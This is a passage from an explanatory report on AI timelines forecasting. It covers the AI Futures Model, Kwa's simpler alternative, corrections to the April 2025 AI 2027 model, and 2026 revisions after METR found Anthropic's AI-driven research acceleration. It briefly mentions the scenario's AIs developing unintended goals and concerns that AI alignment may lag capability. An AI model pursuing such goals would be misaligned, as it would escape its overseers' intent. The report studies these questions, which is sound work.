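- how much research slows down with a tenth of the experiment compute
- how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour
- how good an AI's research taste is when it first becomes an AC

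The 2024 growth rate matters for takeoff because past progress is evidence of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If software improved quickly for a given increase in research effort, ideas were not getting much harder to find, so AI researchers could keep up the pace for longer.

### Why early dates go with fast takeoffs

While using the website, Kwa noticed that raising the difficulty factor from 0.90 to 1.00 increased the time between AC and ASI from 2.7 years to more than four, even though the time horizon is supposed to matter only until AC.

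A member of the project guessed that the factor affected takeoff only by delaying its start to a period when compute grows more slowly. If so, any other change that delayed AC equally should have the same effect on takeoff. The test supported this:

| Change | AC | ASI | Takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty factor raised to 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Present doubling time raised to 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |

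The same author later acknowledged that the test can't fully isolate the effect of slower compute growth. Raising the effective compute that an AC needs also makes the automation curve less steep, which changes how efficient AI is at coding when takeoff begins. The author still guessed that compute growth mattered more.

Slower compute growth is only part of the explanation, since runs with an early AC are also more likely to have a taste-only singularity.

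Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the real world would show the same pattern, and he wanted to think about it more. He argued that if AC takes a long time to arrive, companies will have accumulated an enormous stock of chips by then, and that the first methods to reach AC will probably use compute inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for quick improvement. A late takeoff could therefore be extremely fast. His argument concerns the size of the chip stock, whereas the model's late takeoffs are slow mainly because that stock is growing slowly.

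### Thirty-three parameters

Soon after the release, Kwa commented that the number of parameters was "a bit overwhelming" and that readers had to trust both the parameter estimates and the choice of equations. Kwa couldn't find the equations in one place and asked Anthropic's Claude to compile them, but some terms remained undefined. The authors replied that some parameters mattered much more than others, and that users could simplify the model by switching off several features.

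METR's later note argues that a more detailed model can be more accurate, but can also be harder to understand, more sensitive to its assumptions and more prone to overfitting, which means matching quirks of past data that won't continue.

The sensitivity results partly answer this objection, because a reader checking the AC date can concentrate on three parameters and mostly ignore the others. But two of the three, the difficulty factor and the horizon requirement, are among the hardest to measure. A simpler model with the same two guesses would have almost the same uncertainty about the AC date.

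Another reader asked whether anyone could test the model before an AC arrived or 2031 ended without one, and wanted smaller milestones with a named forecaster for each prediction. People can check some of the model's predictions sooner, because every run also gives a path for coding uplift.

### A model with eight parameters

Kwa's alternative, which METR published in February 2026, took about 15 hours to build and write up. It treats all AI research and development as one set of tasks, with no separate research taste. If AI can do a share *f* of them, software efficiency, *S*, improves according to

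dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

*L* is the human research staff, concentrated on the tasks AI can't do, and *C* is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β means the same as before. The automated share follows a logistic curve like the one in the AI Futures Model, with *v* again setting its steepness, but its ceiling is 100% instead of 105%.

Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that delay automation: AI never automates everything, extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, and time horizons don't grow superexponentially. The remaining values are educated guesses. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, that AI could already do 25% to 50% of the tasks, and that going from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

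A rough calculation from these guesses assumes that AI can do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 and that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year (fivefold from software and 2.6-fold from compute). The date when AI can do 99% then depends only on *v*. Kwa states this parameter as 1/*v*, and a higher 1/*v* means slower automation.

| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Date of 99% automation |
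| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 (fastest in Kwa's range) | 2,100-fold | Start of 2029 |
| 2.85 (middle) | 2.1 million-fold | Late 2031 |
| 4.2 (slowest) | 2.1 billion-fold | Mid-2034 |

In the full simulation, AI speeds up research, but ideas also become harder to find and growth in compute and staff slows. The median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032 (the note also gives mid-2032), about a year after the date in the middle row. The difference is larger in slow cases. At a 1/v of 3.6, constant growth would give early 2033, but the simulation gives about 2036.

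Slow automation and a high β delay the result most. The relative importance of labour and compute makes little difference, because both grow quickly. In most runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times as high as at the start, and software is at least a thousand times as efficient, even though AI never fully automates research.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa defines a wall as growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030 while companies find neither better architectures nor new ways to turn spending into progress. The conclusion seems too confident, because the AI Futures Model already projects that slowdown in growth and the other conditions are plausible. Kwa's model also draws every parameter independently from a range with fixed ends, so extreme values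 rarely coincide and the spread of dates is narrower than it would be if slow progress in one area made slow progress in another more likely. Kwa gives little weight to the exact dates and sees no practical way to test the model on the past, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

The two models forecast different milestones, but their dates agree fairly well. Lifland's adjusted median for AC was mid-2032. The agreement suggests that forecasts of extensive automation in the early 2030s don't depend on the AI Futures Model's more elaborate features. It is weaker evidence that the forecasts are right, because Kwa took the law for software progress and the compute projection after 2030 from the AI Futures Model.

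### The case for explicit modelling

The AI Futures Project agrees that nobody should fully trust its model or any other. It argues that forecasters have to combine many considerations somehow, and that doing so in an explicit model lets other people see which ones most affect the result. Someone who rejects Lifland's 125-year requirement can change it and see how much the forecast date moves, which they couldn't do if Lifland had forecast by intuition alone.

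The authors also found that building a model helped them decide which arguments deserved attention. Their best guess is that extrapolating trends with numbers has a better track record than intuition alone. A physician commenting on the blog compared the model to the ones doctors use to estimate a patient's prognosis, which inform a decision but don't determine it. Kokotajlo endorsed the model more modestly, saying he didn't trust its timelines very much but trusted no other single method more.

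## Why the December model gave later dates than the April 2025 model

With Lifland's parameters at their medians, the April 2025 model gave January 2027 as the arrival date of the superhuman coder (SC), while the December model gives December 2031. New parameter values account for only about one year of this roughly five-year difference. The largest share, about two years, comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.

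### The two April methods

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the SC in two ways. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought an SC would need a horizon of ten working years, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Lifland put a 45% probability on exponential growth, 45% on superexponential growth, and 10% on growth slower than exponential. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The method then added a few months for the SC's speed and cost requirements, and subtracted about one month because companies have better systems internally than they release.

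The result was an amount of progress, measured in months at the 2024 pace. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 16.3 doublings, which is 37 months of progress in the superexponential case and 73 in the exponential one. The simulation then shortened the wait, because AI would speed up research along the way. Lifland's median guess was that an SC would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster. A simple calculation without any such speedup shows how much the April dates owed to it:

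| Growth of the time horizon | SC date without AI speedups | SC date in the April model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superexponential | Mid-2028 | January 2027 |
| Exponential | Mid-2031 | September 2028 |

The other method, benchmarks and gaps, began with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. A curve fitted to past scores suggested that AI would match the best humans on these tasks in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then estimated how long AI would take to get from there to real work at an AI company. Lifland's median estimates included 18 months for handling longer tasks, three for larger codebases and six for working without automatic feedback. With his estimates, the median SC date was December 2028, compared with August 2027 for time-horizon extension. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same method with their own estimates and got 2032.

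Lifland trusted the benchmarks-and-gaps method more because it explicitly accounted for the differences between benchmark tasks and real ones. But the comparison with the December model uses the time-horizon-extension method, which is simpler and closer to the new one.

### Where the five years came from

The five-year figure compares superexponential growth in both models, since the December model's median setting is also superexponential. If the old model used exponential growth instead, the difference would be three and a quarter years. The AI Futures Project divides the five years as follows:

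| Change | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the SC | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

New parameter values therefore explain less than half of the shift. Even if the compute and staffing projections also count as parameters, the total is only two of the five years.

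New data accounts for about 0.6 years of the delay from parameter changes, because 80% horizons grew more slowly than the April medians predicted. Those medians implied a horizon of a little over half an hour by August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, but METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 25 minutes. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that looking only at 80% horizons leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50%.

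The change in the last row of the table corrects an omission. The April model treated research labour as the only input to software progress, so a company's supply of chips for experiments did not affect how fast its software improved.

### Overestimated speedups

The two-year item comes from two mistakes and one optimistic choice. One mistake was ignoring diminishing returns to research. Lifland corrected this in a May 2025 update prompted by a reader named Peter Johnson. The correction alone moved the median SC date 13 months later in the time-horizon extension model and eight months later in the benchmarks and gaps model. Together with smaller changes, it moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029.

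The other mistake concerned AI systems partway between those of 2025 and an SC. The model had to assign them a speedup, and it did so by interpolating on a logarithmic scale. Lifland and Jurkovic give an example in which current AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.1 and an SC by 8.5. The code set the speedup at the halfway point to

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had intended to interpolate only the gain from AI, which is the speedup minus 1:

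1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

An AI halfway to the SC therefore tripled the pace of algorithmic progress when it should have less than doubled it.

The effect on dates was smaller than that, because the model attributed only half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to compute. An algorithmic speedup of *v* makes overall progress (1 + *v*)/2 times as fast, which is 2.03 at the halfway point with the bug and 1.44 without it. Over the whole path, AI cuts the wait to 52% of its original length with the bug and to 65% without it. The bug brings the date forward by about five months in the superexponential case, where the SC needs 41 months of progress including the speed and cost requirements, and by about ten months in the exponential case, where it needs 77. In the authors' simulations, the effect on the median was nine months.

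The same error can make a difference of five months or ten, depending on the other settings. The AI Futures Project's division of the five years among its changes is therefore only a rough guide, since each change would have had a different effect if the project had made them in a different order.

The bug accounts for only half of the excess speedup. The rest came from a modeling choice, since even the interpolation Lifland intended gave a larger speedup than the December model does.

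### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the April timelines model, arguing that the superexponential curve had little justification, the model fitted past data badly, and the write-up misdescribed parts of the code. The model's authors replied in a comment at the time and more fully shortly before the December release, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They admitted several errors but disagreed that the model was bad.

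titotal's most useful test was to run the model backwards. For years before 2025 it gave speedups below 1, as if researchers would have worked faster with no AI at all. The cause was the interpolation bug, and the authors acknowledge that they would have found it themselves if they had tried the same test. They paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. With every correction in place, including Johnson's, the median SC date in time-horizon extension moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The December model's median is five years later than the original one, so repairs to the old model were enough to cover almost half of the distance.

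Fixing the bug also changed how well each curve fits the past. Traced back from 15 minutes in March 2025, the superexponential curve passes two seconds in mid-2019 and the exponential curve does so in late 2021. GPT-3, from 2020, had an estimated 80% horizon of about two seconds, so the superexponential curve is somewhat closer. The authors admit that this closer fit was partly luck. They also doubt that a two-second horizon means much, because METR measured the earliest systems on a different kind of task, and they agree with titotal that many different curves can fit so few points.

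That leaves the choice of curve to theoretical argument. titotal pointed out an odd property of the superexponential formula: the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the horizon today. With a doubling time of 4.5 months and each doubling 10% quicker than the last, that date is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months away, or about the end of 2028, whether AI can currently do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond ones. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI must still have the slow ones ahead of it. This makes the curve coherent, but the date still depends entirely on the present doubling time and the 10% speedup, which was a guess.

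Lifland now thinks the April model should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Besides the argument from infinite horizons, he argues that getting from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task, while getting from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. These skills are much the same in every long project, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once.

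He also considered what horizon today's human coders would have if they worked 100 times faster. They could make 100 attempts in the time normally allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and they could recognise a success, they would succeed 1 − 0.98^100 = 87% of the time. They would therefore pass the 80% mark at any task length where ordinary coders succeed once in 50 attempts. The example makes an infinite horizon seem less strange, but it assumes that the attempts are independent. A team that misunderstands a project may fail 100 times in the same way.

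Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be without checking what his answers implied for the formula, and no single doubling difficulty growth factor fit them all. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied a factor of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years implied about 0.7. His intuition therefore suggests that the formula makes progress too fast at short horizons relative to long ones. He tried other formulas, found none that was better and equally simple, and settled on a median of 0.92 for the December model. The new model's coding date depends more on this factor than on anything else, so titotal's main objection still applies.

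Another complaint concerned a graph that the authors had published with *AI 2027*. It showed time horizons rising along a steep curve, a simplified illustration in which each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the last. Many readers mistook the curve for the model's output. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, had publicly cited new OpenAI results that fell on the curve as support for their forecast. The authors apologised for not using a real run of the model and disclosed another bug they had since found in the curve.

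They also argued that the mistake had understated their case. The curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model with an SC in March 2027, so the same results would have looked even more impressive next to such a run. This is correct, but the results were evidence of a fast doubling time, not of superexponential growth, as the authors acknowledge. By December, 80% horizons had fallen behind the April medians.

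The authors clarified several passages in the write-up but denied that any had misrepresented the code. For example, they had described one case as "exponential" although its horizons grew faster than exponentially in calendar time once AI sped up research.

The remaining disagreement was about whether such a model should influence anyone's decisions. titotal thought people shouldn't base life choices on a model with neither a strong theoretical basis nor successful tests against data. titotal also declined to propose an alternative, believing that precise forecasts would only encourage overconfidence. Lifland answered with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. That person has to act on some view of when AGI will arrive, even if they never put a number on it. The example shows that forecasts are hard to avoid, but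 it doesn't show that a detailed model produces better ones than a rough guess.

### A slower takeoff

The April takeoff forecast was a separate model, which assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that training compute would not grow afterwards. For each step between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help or additional chips, and how much AI would speed them up at the start and end of the step.

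| Step | Median time for humans alone | AI speedup, start to end | Median time with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SC to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 4 years, if the SC isn't already a SAR | 5 to 25 | 4 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 4 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

The speedup rises exponentially over each step. If humans alone would take a time *H*, and the speedup goes from *m*₁ to *m*₂, the time with AI is

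H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

The step from SAR to SIAR comes to 19 × (0.04 − 0.004)/2.3 = 0.3 years. The median total time from SC to ASI was about a year.

The 19 years came from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that an AI equal to the median researcher would arrive after the equivalent of ten years of research and a SAR after five more, a 1.5-fold increase in the total. The step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so the total must grow 1.5² = 2.25-fold, from 15 years to nearly 34, an increase of about 19.

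They summarised these returns in a number, *r*, which is how many times research speed doubles for each doubling of the total research done so far. For speed to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of speed therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast. The length of each doubling relative to the last is

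b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

According to the AI Futures Project, the April model used an *r* of 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, which gives a *b* of 0.64 or 0.78. The April write-up mentions a median *r* of about 4, which gives a *b* of 0.59. With any of these values, each doubling takes much less time than the last, and AI can keep accelerating without new chips.

The December model's median *b* is about 1.2, which corresponds to an *r* of only 0.79. The authors attribute most of the change, by elimination, to how fast AI's research taste improves. Their estimate of the gap between the best and the median researcher rose slightly, from 3.25 to 3.7, which should make takeoff faster, and they consider their new estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find fairly aggressive. If that second estimate stayed the same, AI's taste would have to improve about 2.6 times as fast as in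 the December median to bring *b* down to 0.7.

Neither model based this rate on direct measurements. The April value came from a guess that people would need about four years to get from an SC to a SAR, but the December value at least drew on data about AI's progress in other skills.

The December model also has fewer extreme outcomes. Without growth in compute, an April run in which returns diminished too quickly could stall almost indefinitely, and April's 80% interval for ASI ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In the December model, compute keeps growing, so slow runs reach ASI sooner. Fast takeoffs remain quite possible, with a 38% chance that going from SC to ASI takes no longer than the April median.

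Combining the two forecasts in one simulation also removed an inconsistency. For the SC milestone, Lifland had used a median speedup of 8.5 in the timelines model, while the takeoff model used 5.

### The most likely year and the median

On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project corrected newspaper reports that treated the change as the authors abandoning a confident prediction of AGI in 2027. It explained that the authors had never been confident in any particular year, and that 2027 had been their most likely year (the mode), not their median. The Guardian, the Independent and others had compared this old mode with the date the December model gave with median parameters, and the Washington Post had also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.

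Forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates, which moves the median later but not the mode, so the two can differ by years. In Lifland's original run of time-horizon extension, the most likely year for an SC was 2026 and the median was August 2027. After the May 2025 update, the most likely year was 2027 and the median was February 2029. Comparing the mode of one forecast with the median of another can therefore produce an apparent delay of a year or two even if nobody's views have changed.

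The scenario probably encouraged the confusion by giving a specific date for each event. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors tried to depict what they thought most likely on the main questions, but had to fill in details they considered improbable. For example, they thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would develop the particular goals they have in the story.

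The AI Futures Project wrote to each publication about the errors. Only one replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong.

The correction included a history of both forecasters' median dates for AGI. Dashes mark times for which it lists no forecast.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
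| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are less exact. Kokotajlo's first two are rough conversions from probabilities he gave for 2040, and the November 2020 entry refers to a "point of no return" that might come before AGI.

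Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, if a year given without a month is treated as the middle of that year. Both medians moved less than the model's SC date. One reason is that neither forecaster had fully believed the April model. Lifland's median for the SC was already 2030, so he had allowed for part of the effect of some of the model's mistakes before they were found.

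Lifland moved his median to 2033 in July 2025 because of the corrections to the April model and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down. He moved it to 2035 in November after seeing early results from the new model. These delays were small compared with earlier changes in the other direction. Kokotajlo's median had moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and 2022, and Lifland's had moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025. Both forecasters had returned to moving their dates earlier by April 2026, when Kokotajlo and colleagues reported medians about a year and a half earlier than in January.

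## How the forecasts compared with 2026 measurements

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, and each revision moved the dates earlier. The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large AI-driven acceleration below 4%.

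### The revisions of April and August

The table shows each forecaster's median date for the automated coder (AC), after adjustments by judgement.

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Mid-2032 | About the start of 2031 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

Lifland's April date is approximate because Kokotajlo and colleagues reported only that Lifland's forecast had moved about as much as Kokotajlo's. Both moved their dates mainly because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed.

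The August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Some of the earlier forecasts did not make this assumption, which could explain a little of the change since April.

Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's AC dates in August, but Halstead thought they were too confident and cut the chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One of his concerns was that AI's judgement and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill. Today's coding uplift already reflects weaknesses in judgement and alignment, but it could grow more slowly if they became the main obstacle.

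### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project also checks its forecasts by comparing events with the *AI 2027* scenario. For each quantitative prediction, it estimates the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If a metric takes 12 months to make the progress it made in six months in the scenario, its pace is 50%.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They grouped the predictions into categories and combined the category scores in several ways, with results between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought these were worse indicators because they give more weight to categories with more predictions.

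In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the pace, these become about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay the takeoff further, before counting any speedup from AI.

By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on the choice of metrics and the method of combining them. The two gradings aren't strictly comparable, because the AI Futures Project had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute. A pace of 75% would put the AC in mid-2027, and 60% would put it in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his AC forecast one month earlier because of this comparison.

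The qualitative predictions were less accurate in mid-2026 than before. The scenario correctly predicted that coding automation would be the main development of early 2026. It then predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects, but the authors saw no sign of this. They predicted a six-month gap between Chinese and American systems, which was close to the actual gap of about seven months. Their biggest quantitative error was predicting that AI would become more important to the public, when the survey they used showed no increase.

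AI's speedup of software research was also far behind the scenario, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the scenario's start. Three months later, METR's study put the speedup ahead of the scenario.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, and its forecasts for a future model.

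Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

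METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the benchmark index ECI. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

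Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons this figure was lower. Anthropic's older models might have scored below their real ability, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Other factors had probably contributed when the speedup began in late 2025. AI still couldn't make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers had seen early signs that it might soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

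Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two.

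The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning threshold. The company has to judge whether progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the reason. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

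### From twice as fast to 1.7

The AI Futures Model predicts how much AI speeds up progress, so comparing it with METR's result requires removing the part that AI didn't cause. Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been at historical rates because of AI. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72:

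1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Treating the causes as factors that multiply gives 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. The choice of method affects the result much less than the two numbers METR was unsure about.

| Overall pace | If AI caused 80% of the acceleration | If AI caused 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (AECI) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 |

According to Lifland and colleagues, a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It also surprised people outside the project. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Mowshowitz thought the surprise showed poor judgement, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

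### How much faster the researchers would have to be

To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, the people and AI systems doing the research have to speed up by much more. If effective compute normally grows 10.8-fold a year, growing 1.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale means growing 57-fold a year. AI doesn't speed up the growth of training compute, which stays at 3.6-fold a year, so software efficiency has to grow almost 16-fold a year instead of threefold. That is about 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

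Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applied similar reasoning to a doubling of overall progress. Cotra assumed that research labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the labour uplift has to be roughly the square of the software speedup. A software speedup of two to three times would therefore require a labour uplift of four to nine times.

Because ideas get harder to find, the uplift also has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. After six months of growing 2.5 times as fast, software is about 2.3 times as efficient as it would have been. With the December model's median β of 0.315, each further gain is then 1.3 times as hard. To keep growing that fast, research effort has to be about 3.3 times what it would have been, which takes a labour uplift of nearly 11, compared with Cotra's rough estimate of 10.

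This uplift is in speed, as if Anthropic's researchers had ten days for every day that passed outside the company. Cotra doubted that any number of extra hires could have produced the same acceleration. Kokotajlo's August estimate of coding uplift was only 2, and he measured it in parallel labour, which is a less demanding unit.

Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's estimate. But the agreement is weak evidence, because people are bad at judging their own uplift. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, criticising its sample size, framing and coarse response options.

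### Keeping only the simulations that match

The AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to filter its existing simulations. It kept the model and parameter ranges unchanged but discarded the runs without an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

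The filter favours parameter values that make AI useful to research early, and these usually make later progress fast too. Adding a requirement that the speedup was only 1.2 in May 2026 moved the SAR dates later. With both conditions, AI's contribution to the pace has to grow from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. In most of the runs that passed the first filter, it grew even faster.

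The filtered result has two weaknesses. First, fewer than 4% of the runs with Kokotajlo's August parameters had a speedup of at least 1.7, so the forecast depends on unusual combinations of parameters. If the model missed the speedup because its equations are wrong, the runs that pass the filter may match the measurement for the wrong reasons. Second, the filter treats METR's rough estimate as exact. A forecaster who still gave the August distribution some weight would expect the true speedup to be somewhat below 1.7 and the SAR to come somewhat later than February.

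### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues also made forecasts that depend less on the full model.

| Method | SAR date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
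| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |

The research taste method gives July or September, depending on whether it accounts for parameter uncertainty. It assumes that AI progress continues at its recent pace. The filtered model gives an earlier date because it includes further acceleration and because its runs usually start with better research taste. In the median run, AI already matched the median human researcher in September 2026.

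The method based on ECI points gives two dates for the SAR because nobody knows how large the uplift was a year earlier. If the staff's reports are accurate, the date is December 2027. If AI contributed almost nothing then, almost all of the uplift has appeared since, so it is growing faster and the date is July 2027.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use information from Anthropic about the same year of progress, and Davidson's model assumes that software progress will keep accelerating. But the later dates show that the forecast doesn't depend entirely on the filtered simulations. Even the mid-2028 date is earlier than Kokotajlo's August median.

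In November all the authors forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. They gave chances between 35% and 65% that TED-AI, the model's version of AGI, would arrive before 2028. METR's study was their most important reason. The authors published quickly because they thought the result was urgent. They warned that their calculations might contain errors but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

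### Where the model may have gone wrong

The authors considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns coding by AI that is close to the AC milestone.

That is a reasonable place to look because, in the model's equations, speeding up software progress by a factor of 2.5 takes at least 2.5 times the research effort, which is experiment throughput multiplied by the company's average research taste. The next table uses the December values for taste to show how large the coding uplift would have to be at different levels of AI taste. The ceiling is the throughput that unlimited coding labour would achieve.

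| AI's research taste | Throughput needed | Coding uplift needed, ceiling of 10 | Coding uplift needed, ceiling of 201 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal to the median researcher | 2.2 | About 600 | 20 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 1.7 | About 60 | 7 or 8 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 1.2 | 3 | 1.8 |

The model's median uplift at the AC milestone is 32. If AI's taste only matches the median researcher's, coding must therefore be close to full automation, even with the highest ceiling in the authors' range. With a ceiling of 10, it must be far past that point. These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would raise the requirements further.

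AI with much better taste would need only a modest coding uplift. P-Zero's evaluation gives this explanation some support, since a rough conversion of its results put Claude Opus 5.5 about 2.7 standard deviations above the median expert. But the evaluation's tasks came with a defined problem, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Another possible explanation is that people working with AI achieve more than the model allows, because the model leaves out the gains from combining their different strengths.

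### A faster trend or a single jump

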